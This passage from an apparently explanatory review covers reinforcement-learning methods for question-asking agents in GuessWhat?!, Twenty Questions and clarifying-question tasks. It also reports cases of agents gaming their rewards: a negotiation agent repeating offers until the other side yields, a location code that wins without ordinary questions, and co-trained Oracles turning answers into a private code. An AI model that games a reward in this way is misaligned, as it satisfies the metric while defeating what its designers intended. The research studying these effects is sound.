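With $\beta = 0$, the agent chooses greedily. A larger $\beta$ favours uncertain words, and the GuessWhat?! experiments used $\beta = 1$. In the paper's example, an ordinary agent would pick "shirt" as its next word because it has the highest score, while the proposed agent picks "blue", which has a somewhat lower score but more uncertainty.

In games with five questions on new pictures, the method raised success from 56.5 to 59.0 percent with sampling, from 58.4 to 59.8 with greedy choice and from 58.4 to 60.6 with beam search. These gains are smaller than those of Zhao and Tresp's two successful variants, but the comparison is cleaner because the question generator and Guesser kept their original design. With a Guesser like Zhao and Tresp's, the agent reached 67.1 percent. In comparing their method with tempering, Abbasnejad and colleagues list only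 62.6 percent for tempering, which matches Zhao and Tresp's figure for the older agent without it.

People also guessed better from the new agent's dialogues. They found the target in 79 percent of 50 games, compared with 70 percent with the REINFORCE agent and 52 percent with the supervised model. The nine-point advantage over REINFORCE is only four or five games, so it could be chance.

A word with an uncertain score doesn't necessarily lead to an informative question. The standard deviation measures how uncertain the network is about the word's value, while information gain measures how much a question reduces uncertainty about the target. A rare, badly learned word could have a high standard deviation without helping the Guesser identify the target. Abbasnejad and colleagues didn't measure information gain, vocabulary or repetition.

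They also tried the method in a negotiation game, in which two agents divide books, hats and balls that each values differently. The REINFORCE agent averaged 7.1 out of 10 points. The new agent averaged 8.09 with $\beta = 1$, 8.27 with $\beta = 10$ and 8.21 with $\beta = 1000$. The researchers attribute the slight decline at $\beta = 1000$ to risky offers that lost the agent some deals. One tactic the new agent learned was to repeat the same proposal until the other side gave in, so exploration can lead to repetition when repetition works.

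### Temperature in today's language models

Recent experiments with language models, mostly on reasoning tasks, also suggest that the right amount of randomness depends on the situation. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that training was more stable at a temperature of 1.2 early on, and that high temperatures late in training prevented collapse. In *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 helped, but raising it further didn't reliably help. One reason no single temperature is always best may be that the best value changes during training, as *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) points out.

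Both of Zhao and Tresp's more successful ideas have modern counterparts. The model in *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) learns from the task reward which temperature to use at each point, much as their dynamic variant sets a temperature for each word. The learned temperatures led to better reasoning than fixed or scheduled ones.

*TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mixes low and high temperatures, as the parallel variant does, but without increasing the number of samples. It also avoids the mismatch described above, because the update differentiates the same tempered probabilities that produced the answers. The model learns from the high-temperature answers and uses the low-temperature ones only for comparison. On six mathematics tests, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 69.4 percent, compared with 67.0 percent for ordinary GRPO. Some of this gain may not come from exploration,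 because the method also gives more credit to words that are sensitive to temperature.

Sampling words at random is a limited form of exploration. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that temperature doesn't systematically lead a model to try different structures. An agent may phrase a question about location in ten ways without ever asking about colour.

### Going back to before the collapse

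*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds exploration only when training seems to need it. Its agent, a nine-billion-parameter model, answers research questions by searching the web and examining images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. Late in training, the agent's entropy dropped sharply, it kept following a narrow set of search strategies, and its scores stopped improving.

The program compares moving averages of entropy and of the answer score. If entropy has fallen by more than a set amount while the score has barely changed for several checks in a row, the program restores the policy from before the collapse and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus (a weight of 0.005) and a lower learning rate (1.5 millionths instead of 2). Falling entropy alone doesn't trigger the rescue, since a policy should become more certain as it learns.

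In the reported run, Tai and colleagues went back to step 20 and trained for five more steps. Entropy recovered, and the agent reached 42.3 percent on a web-research test, higher than the original run scored after step 20. This is encouraging, but it is only one pair of runs, and two settings changed at once. The lower learning rate may explain some of the improvement, because it slows the policy's narrowing to the strategies it already uses most. The reward also penalises repeated searches, so entropy was not the only protection against repetition.

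It is easy to add too much randomness. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy first collapsed, then exploded in the next two versions. Li and colleagues found that the entropy of household and shopping agents can rise and fall in cycles, and saw a small model's shopping reward drop abruptly after a spike in entropy. According to *EPO* (2025), the main problem for agents that act over many turns is uncontrolled swings in entropy, which build up from turn to turn when the reward comes only at the end.

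### Varied wording that ignores the input

An agent can collapse even when its entropy is high, so *RAGEN-2* separates the entropy of outputs for a given input from mutual information, which measures how much the output depends on the input. The paper uses the term "template collapse" for high entropy combined with low mutual information.

To detect this collapse, they take the reasoning texts from a training batch and compute how probable the model makes each text under every input in the batch. If the texts depend on their inputs, each text should be most probable under its own input. In a batch with 64 inputs, a fully collapsed model would meet this test for 1.56 percent of its texts, the chance level. A second measure compares the log-probability of a text under its own input with the log of its average probability over all inputs.

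Two GuessWhat?! pictures illustrate the second measure. Suppose "is it a giraffe?" has a probability of 0.4 for a picture of giraffes and 0.001 for a street scene. The average is about 0.2, so the question is about twice as probable for the giraffe picture as it is on average, a difference of 1 bit. If "is it in left?" has a probability of 0.5 for both pictures, the difference is zero.

In training runs with a three-billion-parameter model, mutual information fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for measures of entropy. Mutual information is the better warning sign, although a correlation of +0.39 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

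The proposed cause is the weak reward signal that results when all attempts at a task earn similar rewards. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus, however, push about equally hard on every task, whatever the input. *RAGEN-2* gives a bound on the update from the reward for an input $x$:

$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x) \rVert \le C\, \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)$ is the variance of the reward across attempts at the same task, and $C$ is a constant. With a win-or-lose reward and a success rate $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time and 0.0475 for one it solves 95 percent of the time. On tasks with little variance, an entropy bonus can therefore keep the wording varied while the content drifts away from the input.

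As a test, the researchers trained four agents on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. At each step, they sorted the tasks by reward variance and gave each agent a different quarter of them to train on.

| Tasks used for training | Success (%) | Mutual information (estimate) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1 | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5 | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7 | 0.81 | 1.41 |
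| Lowest variance | 11.0 | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The agent trained on the lowest quarter had higher entropy than the one trained on the second quarter but solved little more than half as many puzzles, so ranking the two by entropy alone would have put the worse agent first.

Before each update, the program ranks the tasks by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for, say, 90 percent of the total variance. With PPO, this raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.9 to 28.9 percent and on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, from 67.0 to 77.9 percent. It made almost no difference on two mathematics tasks where the agent already scored above 90 percent.

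Filtering doesn't always help. With GRPO, it lowered success on FrozenLake by 3 points, and by 5 points in a separate test of the same combination. In that test the tasks had similar variances, so the filter also discarded useful examples. Filtering's advantage on FrozenLake also disappeared when most of the agent's moves had random results, because luck then creates variance that the agent can't learn from.

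One comparison weakens the evidence that mutual information and success are linked. The researchers kept every task but used only the eight best and eight worst attempts at each, instead of dropping whole tasks. The success rate on Sokoban rose from 12.9 to 16.8 percent, while estimated mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.20. An agent can evidently improve while its reasoning becomes less specific to the input, at least by this measure.

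The mechanism also can't fully explain the early GuessWhat?! agents, since plain REINFORCE has no KL penalty or entropy bonus that could outweigh a weak reward. Those agents may still have had the same symptom. Zhao and Tresp's REINFORCE agent asked the same five opening questions about a picture of a street full of cars and a picture of a group of giraffes. Scoring its questions against other pictures, before and after tempering, would show whether the higher temperature made them depend more on the picture or only changed their wording.

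## Rewarding only the final result

A GuessWhat?! agent learns from one number per game, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Critics say this reward has two faults. The first is poor credit assignment, because every question in a winning dialogue gets the same credit, including the useless ones. The second is that the reward doesn't measure language quality, so an agent gains nothing by asking varied or well-formed questions. Better credit assignment would mainly improve an agent's strategy and could leave its wording as poor as before.

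### Eight questions and one win

Suppose a picture contains eight objects, and the agent asks eight questions of five tokens each. Three questions each halve the candidates, leaving one object, and the other five are repeats. The Guesser picks the right object, which earns a reward of 1. With a baseline of 0.4, REINFORCE gives each of the 40 tokens a weight of 0.6. The repeats contain 25 of those tokens, so most of the reinforcement goes to questions that ruled out no objects.

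Over many games this should even out, because repeats also occur in losing games, where training makes them less likely. Suppose that at some point the agent is equally likely to repeat itself or to ask a useful question. It wins 50 percent of games after the repeat and 56 percent after the useful question. With a baseline of 0.53, the repeat has an average weight of −0.03 and the useful question +0.03. Training therefore favours the useful question in the long run, although we can't tell from any single game which question contributed to the result.

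Noise makes the average weight hard for training to detect. The weight in any one game is +0.47 or −0.53, more than fifteen times as large as that average. Even if all 64 games in a batch reached this same choice, the update would favour the repeat about three times in ten. The difference in win rates reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,100 such games. Real games vary in their pictures and earlier questions, so the agent meets any particular choice much less often.

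Averaging also doesn't discourage a repeated question that is useless but harmless. If the agent has already asked its useful questions and has turns to spare, the repeat doesn't change its chance of winning, so the repeat's average weight is zero. Training can still favor a better question over the repeat, but only if the agent sometimes asks one.

An agent rewarded only for winning could succeed without asking ordinary questions. *Answerer in Questioner's Mind* (Lee, Heo and Zhang, 2018) cites an experiment by Han and colleagues in which a fixed set of questions about location won 94.34 percent of games in five turns. Each question divided the picture into three strips, and the answers "yes", "no" and "not applicable" each stood for one strip. Five such answers can distinguish $3^5 = 243$ regions. This code beats human players, but someone who took "not applicable" in its usual sense couldn't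 use it. Developers can reward the quality of a question separately. *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) did this for peer-review questions with a learned score, but human judges still gave the results 0.66 out of 3, compared with 1.57 for questions by people.

### Three extra rewards

In *Asking the Difficult Questions*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2017) tried to give GuessWhat?! agents more guidance during the game. They kept REINFORCE and the usual Oracle and Guesser, allowed at most five questions, and used the sum of three rewards as the training signal.

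The goal reward is larger for a shorter game. If the agent wins after $J$ questions out of a possible $J_{\max}$, it gets

$$r_g = 1 + \lambda\, \frac{J_{\max}}{J}$$

and if it loses, it gets 0. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a win is worth 1.1 after five questions and 1.25 after two.

The progress reward compares the Guesser's probability for the target $o^*$ before and after question $j$:

$$r_p = p_j(o^*) - p_{j-1}(o^*)$$

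A question that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.5 earns 0.3, and one that lowers it gets a negative reward.

To compute the informativeness reward, the Oracle answers the question once for every object in the picture, as if that object were the target. The reward is $\eta = 0.1$ if the answers are not all the same, and 0 otherwise.

These rewards divide credit among the questions less sharply than they seem to. In Zhang and colleagues' update, a word's credit is the sum of all rewards from that word to the end of the game, minus a baseline. From the fourth question onward, the progress rewards add up to $p_5 - p_3$, whichever question made the progress. A useless fourth question therefore shares the credit for an excellent fifth, and it also gets the full goal reward if the agent wins. Still, the progress reward measures the result more finely, since a losing dialogue that left the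 target with a probability of 0.45 scores better than one that left it with 0.05.

The table gives success rates on new pictures.

| Success (%) | Sampling | Greedy choice | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 39.2 | 40.8 | 44.6 |
| Success reward only | 56.5 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Goal reward | 58.2 | 59.3 | 59.4 |
| Goal and informativeness | 58.5 | 59.7 | 60.1 |
| Goal and progress | 59.3 | 60.6 | 60.5 |
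| All three | 59.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 |

With greedy choice, the three rewards together add 2.3 points. The bonus for short games adds 0.9 and the progress reward 1.3. The informativeness reward adds only 0.1 to that, which is well within chance. The success-reward figures are the revised ones from the code page of Strub and colleagues, who trained for 80 passes through the pictures. Zhang and colleagues trained for 100, so the change in reward may not explain the whole difference.

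They also compared the questions themselves:

| | Supervised model | Success reward only | All three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that separate the objects, in won games (%) | 84.7 | 86.3 | 87.7 |
| Won games in which the target's probability kept rising (%) | 50.8 | 57.3 | 60.7 |
| Success with human guessers (%) | 52 | 70 | 76 |

On all three measures, the success reward alone brought more than half of the total improvement over imitation. A terminal reward can evidently make questions more informative. The result with human guessers is less certain, because it comes from 50 pictures, each counted as a win if at least two of three people chose correctly. The agent with all three rewards won only three more games than the one with the success reward alone.

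The informativeness reward is also crude. Among eight equally likely objects, a question that singles out one gives 0.54 bits of information and a question that splits them four and four gives 1 bit, but both receive a reward of 0.1. The reward also doesn't depend on what the agent has already asked. In the doughnut game, the agent would get the bonus every time it asked "is it in top?", as long as some objects in the picture were at the top and others weren't. The percentages in the first row of the table have the same weakness, so an agent can score well on them while constantly repeating itself.

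### Information gain as a reward

An obvious improvement is to reward each question by the number of bits of information it gains. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) does this for a program that plans its questions by searching through possible dialogues. The program also adds the expected rewards of the questions that could follow to each question's own reward.

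Rewarding questions by the number of bits they remove can undervalue those asked late in a game. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) measures the uncertainty among $N$ equally likely candidates as $\log_2 N$ bits, so eight objects give 3 bits. But if only two objects remain and one has a probability of 0.9, just 0.47 bits are left. A question that identifies the object then earns less than half as much as a good opening question. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* therefore measures the share of the remaining uncertainty that a question is expected to remove.

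In GuessWhat?!, rewarding information alone worked badly. Shukla, Elmadjian and colleagues (2019), in *What Should I Ask?*, measured how far each answer moved the Guesser's probabilities. If $p(o)$ is the probability of object $o$ before the question and $q(o)$ the probability after the answer, the measure is

$$D = \sum_o p(o) \log \frac{p(o)}{q(o)}$$

This rewards any large change, even one that adds confusion. Suppose one of two objects has a probability of 0.9, and a misleading answer makes the two equally likely. Then $D$ is 0.53 bits, although uncertainty has risen by the same amount.

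To prevent this, Shukla and colleagues multiplied $D$ by the skewness of the new probabilities, which is high when a few objects stand out and zero in the fifty-fifty case. They also set the value of a repeated question to zero. The agent received the sum of the values of all its questions if it won, and nothing if it lost. With greedy choice on new pictures, the success rate was 51.6 percent with $D$ alone, 57.5 percent with skewness, and 58.8 percent when repeated questions also counted for nothing.

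The agent trained with the full reward repeated 0.27 questions per dialogue, compared with 0.82 for the original REINFORCE agent. The full reward made a win with repeated questions worth less than a win without them. Better credit assignment can't explain the drop, because every word in a dialogue still received the same total reward.

Shukla and colleagues also report a lower score for Zhang and colleagues' agent than for Strub and colleagues' agent, which was trained on success alone. This ranking is unreliable because several of the figures they list for Strub and colleagues' agent, such as 62.0 percent with sampling, match the original paper's percentages of the human score, which are higher than its percentages of games won.

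### Choosing questions by calculation

Lee, Heo and Zhang had a program calculate which question to ask, without reward training. Before the game, the program draws 200 questions from the human training dialogues. An object detector lists the likely candidates in the picture, and each candidate starts with the same probability. A separate network predicts how the Oracle would answer each question about each object.

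Let $\hat p(c)$ be the current probability of object $c$, and $\tilde p(a \mid c, q)$ the predicted probability of answer $a$ to question $q$ if $c$ is the target. The program asks the question with the highest expected information gain,

$$I(q) = \sum_a \sum_c \hat p(c)\, \tilde p(a \mid c, q) \ln \frac{\tilde p(a \mid c, q)}{\tilde p(a \mid q)}$$

where $\tilde p(a \mid q)$ is the probability of the answer averaged over the objects. After the Oracle replies, the program multiplies each $\hat p(c)$ by $\tilde p(a \mid c, q)$ and rescales. If a "yes" has a probability of 0.9 for a car and 0.1 for a tree, hearing "yes" turns even odds into nine to one.

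This program won 72.89 percent of games with five questions and 78.72 percent with ten. A control that updated its probabilities the same way but asked randomly chosen human questions won 46.36 percent with five. In a closer comparison, both versions drew from the same unfiltered questions and used a prediction network trained separately from the Oracle. The version that chose questions by information gain won 65.66 percent and the one that chose at random won 42.48 percent, so choosing by information gain raised the win rate by about 23 percentage points.

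The supervised question generator could already produce questions good enough for this strategy. In another test, the program chose from 100 opening questions generated for the picture and won 70.74 percent of games with five questions. An agent that used the same kind of generator to select each next question won 46.8 percent. The two also made their final guess differently, so the questions don't explain the whole gap, but the random control suggests that they explain most of it.

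Choosing questions by information gain didn't remove redundancy, though. In one printed game, the program used four of its five questions to ask, in slightly different words, whether the object was human. This is probably because it treats every answer as new evidence, even when the question paraphrases an earlier one. Lee and colleagues had a filter that rejected pairs of questions that would get the same answer at least 95 percent of the time. It improved the dialogues noticeably but raised success by only about a point, so here too the quality of the language is partly independent of success.

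Lee and colleagues also argue that training on reward and choosing questions by information gain have the same goal. Suppose an agent wants the target's log-probability to be as high as possible after the next answer. On average, that log-probability equals the current one plus the question's information gain. The question can't change the current log-probability, so the best question is the most informative one. The argument is an approximation because it covers only one turn and replaces winning or losing with a log-probability. But it suggests that the terminal reward in GuessWhat?! favours roughly the right questions and that the difficulty is learning to ask them from so little feedback.

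### When asking costs reward

Many designers subtract a little reward for every turn, which can discourage the agent from asking questions before it knows how to use the answers. In *Towards Goal-Oriented Agents for Evolving Problems Observed via Conversation*, Free, Langworthy and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to move a square to a circle on a six-by-six grid that it couldn't see. On each turn, it could ask a simulated user where things were or tell the user to move the square. The agent lost 1 point per turn, earned 60 for reaching the circle, and lost another 30 if it ran out of turns.

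The agent could sometimes end the game with a lucky move but never with a question, so it first learned to explore without asking. Rewarding only the final result delayed the better strategy of asking questions but didn't prevent it, and questions eventually made up about 39 percent of the agent's turns. Free and colleagues trained the agent with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and doesn't use policy gradients, so this delay doesn't depend on the REINFORCE update. Small bonuses for asking questions and for moving closer to the circle sped up training slightly but left the success rate at 79 percent.

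Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* that without a penalty for questions, an agent could instead keep asking forever if every answer makes success a little more likely. One remedy they describe is to multiply the final score by $\gamma^n$ after $n$ questions, with $\gamma$ below 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, eight questions reduce a perfect score of 1 to 0.43.

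Mukherjee and colleagues' own method spreads the reward for a conversation equally over all of the agent's turns, as REINFORCE does in GuessWhat?!. It learns from stored conversations and standardises their rewards to reduce noise. They report higher rewards and better language than from two common alternatives, imitating only the best conversations and learning from pairs of better and worse replies. Equal credit can evidently work when the starting model is a capable language model and the conversations are short.

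### Credit for single turns in language models

The best evidence that credit assignment matters is still the number-guessing experiment of Nath and colleagues, in which success roughly tripled when only the division of credit changed. Auzina and colleagues, whose Twenty Questions agents also appeared earlier, changed the reward as well. They asked how probable the agent itself considered the secret word after each answer. If $b_t$ is this probability after turn $t$, the reward for the turn is

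$$r_t = r_{\text{end}} + \lambda \max(\log b_t - \log b_{t-1},\, 0) + r_{\text{pen}}$$

Here $r_{\text{end}}$ is the reward for finding the word, and $r_{\text{pen}}$ contains the penalties for repeats, bad formatting and extra turns. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a question that doubles the probability earns about 0.07. Training then compares each turn with the same turn in 15 other attempts, so two questions in one game can get different credit.

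Before using this signal for training, Auzina and colleagues tested whether it identified helpful questions. At every turn, a model not yet trained on the signal generated eight questions. The researchers obtained an answer to each and kept the question that most increased the probability of the secret word. This raised success for all three models tested, showing that the signal does identify helpful questions, although the method can't be used as a strategy because it requires knowing the word.

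The comparison agent had the same penalties but no reward for belief changes, and its repeats fell more slowly during training. Rewarding useful questions therefore reduced repetition beyond what the penalties achieved. The new agent also found more words than the supervised model even when both got up to 128 attempts at each word, so the gain wasn't just a sharper preference for what the supervised model already did well.

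Success was highest when the bonus had a weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, and training collapsed at 0.5 and above. Counting decreases in belief as negative rewards also made training worse, because large negative values could outweigh the reward for winning. But ignoring decreases may create a loophole. If the probability rises, falls and rises again, the agent is rewarded for both rises. A small $\lambda$ limits how much reward it could gain this way.

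*ICA* (2026) divides credit among turns according to the evidence each one finds. Its agent answers questions by searching the web. A program ranks the retrieved pages by usefulness, and the turns that found the best ones get positive credit. When an attempt fails, turns that kept searching get more credit than premature answers.

Agents can still repeat themselves when they are rewarded after every turn, as the GuessWhich agents of Murahari and colleagues did. This was probably because their internal state hardly changed in response to the answers, a problem that a more precise reward can't fix.

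### Judging a question by what follows

Chat assistants have a related problem because developers often train them on the quality of a single reply. A clarifying question looks worse than an answer if nobody sees what the user says next. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) judges replies after one more exchange with a simulated user. Models trained on these judgements answered questions better than models trained on judgements of single replies.

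Single-reply training can also make a model worse at using feedback. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a model on mathematics problems with one attempt each, then let it try again after mistakes. In about 70 percent of the cases it never solved, it gave the same wrong answer five times. The model was repeating answers rather than questions, but the cause is similar, since the reward had never depended on what the model did after being told it was wrong. Liu and colleagues then trained over several attempts, giving less reward for later successes and subtracting a penalty of $\lambda(1 - E/T)$, where $E$ is the number of different answers in $T$ attempts. The penalty for five identical answers was $0.8\lambda$. Compared with single-attempt training, this raised success over several attempts by up to 14 percent.

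*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to whole conversations. It scores a reply by having a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns, repeating this several times, and averaging the results. The score combines task success, a penalty for long text, and another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code immediately but includes steps the user didn't want, and another asks which tool and options the user prefers. Both replies score zero on the task if they are judged immediately, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. The question scores much higher when judged two or three turns later, because by then it has led to a correct program. In a document-editing task, rewards based on later turns also produced better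 documents, shorter conversations and higher engagement ratings than immediate rewards did.

The best control for these agents is the same eight-billion-parameter model instructed to ask questions. It solved 11.0 percent of the coding tasks and 12.5 percent of the mathematics problems. After training with one version of the new reward, the model solved 13.0 and 16.5 percent. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, writing took 10.4 percent less time with the trained model than with the original.

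The trained model also asked unnecessary questions, because looking ahead had taught it to ask more but not to tell reliably which questions it still needed to ask. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 52.8 percent of the ambiguous cases, up from 16.3 percent, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90.4 to 72.3 percent. One participant in the study complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

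Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, dealt with this partly by comparing questions at the same point in a conversation. They took complete requests to a commercial assistant and removed the goal, or the goal and some details. A simulated user revealed a missing piece only if the model asked about it. For training, a stronger language model with access to the missing pieces proposed several questions at each point, and the program mapped where each would lead.

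Each question's reward had two parts. The immediate part depended on how many missing pieces the reply to that question supplied, up to a cap. The lookahead part was the average quality of the final answer over several continuations, minus a length penalty. In the table, "coverage" measures how well the final answer fits the full request, from 0 to 1, and "pieces" is the number of missing pieces recovered per question.

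| | Coverage, goal removed | Pieces, goal removed | Coverage, details removed too | Pieces, details removed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the best conversations | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Immediate reward only | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Lookahead reward only | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

With the immediate reward alone, the model collected pieces efficiently but gave poorer final answers, so rewarding information can be short-sighted. The lookahead reward depends only on how conversations end, yet the model trained with it came within 0.01 of the full method's coverage when details were also missing. Rewarding the final result can therefore teach a model to ask good questions if training compares alternatives from the same starting point. Imitating the best conversations also worked fairly well, which suggests that much of the improvement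 over the untrained model came from the stronger model's questions.

The trained model rarely asked unnecessary questions. It responded with a question to 5.2 percent of complete requests, compared with 42.8 percent for the same model given only an instruction to ask. But the simulated user always cooperated when a question matched a missing piece of information, so the researchers regard their gains as an upper bound. Real users give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate.

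## Partners that understand only simple questions

An agent that asks short questions about categories and locations may have adapted well to limited partners. In GuessWhat?!, the Oracle's only information about the target is its category and position, and it answers about one in five human questions incorrectly. The Guesser picks the wrong object after more than a third of human dialogues. Since neither model changes during reward training, the question generator can increase its reward only by asking questions that both handle well.

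Strub and colleagues noticed that their agent favoured questions that name a category ("is it a person?") or a fixed part of the picture ("is it left?"). The Oracle should be able to answer such questions, so they concluded that the agent had tailored its strategy to the Oracle's strengths. The agent also stopped after about four questions, although there was no penalty for asking more. Strub and colleagues suspected that this was because extra, unreliable answers made the Guesser much less accurate.

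### What wrong answers cost

Suppose a question would get a yes for a fraction $p$ of the equally likely candidates, and the Oracle gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whichever object is the target. The agent then hears "yes" with probability $q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$, and the information gain is

$$I = H(q) - H(e), \qquad H(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

A question that splits the candidates evenly gives 1 bit of information if the answers are always right, about 0.53 bits if they are wrong 10 percent of the time, and only 0.03 bits if they are wrong 40 percent of the time. If the Oracle is wrong 40 percent of the time on colour but only 10 percent of the time on location, a plain location question gives about eighteen times as much information as a subtle colour question.

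Unreliable answers also weaken the case for questions that split the objects in half. A question that singles out one of eight objects gains 0.25 bits when answered with a 10 percent error rate, over eight times as much as the evenly splitting colour question. Naming objects one by one can therefore be sensible with this partner, even though it looks like a poor strategy with a truthful one. However, de Vries and colleagues observed that people sometimes fall back on listing objects too, so it isn't always a sign of a bad partner.

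Errors add up quickly over a whole game. In a toy game that Lee and colleagues built, a program has to identify one of 10,000 images, each containing 16 coloured digits, by asking questions such as how many digits are red. With perfect answers, it almost always succeeds within six questions. When the answerer recognises each property correctly 95 percent of the time on average, success falls to 51 percent, and at 90 percent accuracy it falls to 39 percent. Errors do more damage here than in GuessWhat?! because one misread digit is enough to make a count wrong.

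### Which questions the Oracle answers well

*Imagining Grounded Conceptual Representations from Perceptual Information in Situated Guessing Games* (Suglia, Vergari and colleagues, 2020) measured the Oracle's accuracy on each type of human question. It also tested a version that receives a cut-out image of the target but not its category. The last column applies the formula above to the standard Oracle, for a question that splits the candidates evenly. It ignores "not applicable" answers and assumes errors are equally likely for every object.

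| Question type | Standard Oracle (% right) | Oracle that sees the object (% right) | Gain with the standard Oracle (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad category | 97.1 | 88.9 | 0.81 |
| Kind of object | 88.8 | 80.5 | 0.49 |
| Texture | 70.1 | 68.3 | 0.12 |
| Shape | 68.4 | 69.1 | 0.10 |
| Location | 67.5 | 66.9 | 0.09 |
| Colour | 61.8 | 67.3 | 0.04 |
| Size | 60.1 | 65.1 | 0.03 |

The large gap is between category questions and all others. Location is only 5.7 points ahead of colour, which seems too little to explain why the REINFORCE agent asked about location three quarters of the time and almost never about colour. An agent can't rely on category questions alone, because they don't help once the remaining candidates all belong to the same category, such as doughnuts.

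The Oracle's 67.5 percent accuracy on location questions also combines two kinds of question. The Oracle can answer "is it on the left?" from the target's coordinates, but it can't reliably answer "is it to the left of the blue car?" because it has no information about the car. People ask both kinds, while the agent mostly asks the simple kind, so the Oracle is probably right about the agent's location questions more than 67.5 percent of the time. Measuring its accuracy on the agent's questions would show whether this is true.

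### Would a better partner bring richer questions back?

If the agent dropped colour questions because the Oracle answers them badly, it should start asking them again when the Oracle improves. Showing the Oracle the object is not enough, because this lowers its overall accuracy from 78.5 to 73.8 percent. In the table, accuracy rises by about five points on colour questions but falls by about eight on category questions.

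Later Oracles improved. *Modulating early visual processing by language* (2017) reports an error rate of 19.5 percent for an Oracle that receives the object's category, position and cropped image, and uses the question to adjust how the network processes that image. The Oracle in *An Empirical Study on the Generalization Power of Neural Representations* (2021) is right 82.2 percent of the time. To test the adaptation theory directly, researchers could freeze one of these Oracles, train the same question generator against it with REINFORCE, and count the colour questions and distinct words. Even then, colour questions might not return, because the supervised model asks so few that policy gradient has little to reinforce.

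*AFFORDANCE20Q* tests such a swap without retraining the questioners. Its standard Oracle, a 14-billion-parameter language model, agrees with human labels on 98.0 percent of questions about one kind of property and 84.8 percent about another. Most of its errors are on questions that compare sizes, such as "Is the object larger than a shoebox?". Replacing it with GPT-5 changed the success rates of six questioners by at most 2.6 points and left their ranking unchanged, so their weaknesses didn't come from the answers they received during the test. This is little evidence of what a questioner would learn from a better Oracle over thousands of games, and the standard Oracle was already far more accurate than the one in GuessWhat?!.

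### What a limited partner does not explain

Asking an answered question again is hard to defend as an adaptation, because an Oracle that always gives its most probable answer repeats its mistakes. If its mistakes instead varied between attempts, with a 10 percent error rate, asking a question that splits the candidates evenly a second time would add 0.21 bits. Rewording is easier to defend, because the Oracle may misunderstand "in left" but understand "in the left half". Some near-repeats could therefore be useful checks, unlike the four identical questions in the doughnut game.

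Better play was also possible with an Oracle of this quality. A program by Lee and colleagues that chose questions by information gain won far more games than the first REINFORCE agent. Its Oracle also received the picture, but that addition hadn't made earlier Oracles more accurate. The program also had the advantage of allowing for unreliable answers in its final guess. Giving it the Oracle's exact answer probabilities raised its win rate with ten questions only from 78.7 to 82.0 percent, so most of the benefit came from having any reasonable model of the partner.

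Human questions remain useful with this Oracle as well. Testoni and Bernardi's Guesser lost little accuracy when the Oracle's answers replaced the human ones, even though some follow-up questions no longer fitted because people had chosen them after hearing human answers.

Human guessers also found the target more often from the REINFORCE agent's dialogues than from the supervised model's, so reward training did not merely exploit the quirks of one Guesser.

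### When the partners learn too

Researchers can let the partners learn alongside the question generator instead of making them more accurate first. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (Zhu, Zhang and Metaxas, 2017) trained the Oracle by policy gradient with the same win-or-lose reward as the question generator. The Guesser learned to pick the right object using the dialogues the other two produced. People then ranked the questions of five versions by how understandable they were and how well they fitted the picture, with 1 as the best rank.

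| Models that learn from play | Success (%) | Average rank of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question generator | 58.2 | 1.71 |
| Question generator and Guesser | 63.1 | 2.71 |
| Question generator and Oracle | 65.1 | 1.97 |
| Oracle and Guesser | 77.7 | – |
| All three | 82.9 | 4.98 |
| All three, with unnatural questions removed | 81.3 | 3.53 |

When all three were learning, the system came close to the human success rate of 84.4 percent, but its language deteriorated. Questions contained loops such as "is it in front left front left front left?", and the Oracle often answered "not applicable" when the correct answer was yes or no.

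Training only the Oracle and the Guesser raised success from 41.7 percent, the supervised result, to 77.7 percent, with the question generator unchanged. The original system evidently lost many games because its partners were frozen. But the Oracle knows the target's category and position, and training can turn its answers into a code for them. An Oracle that uses all three answers equally often can send up to 1.58 bits per turn, compared with 1 bit for yes and no alone, which may be why "not applicable" became so common.

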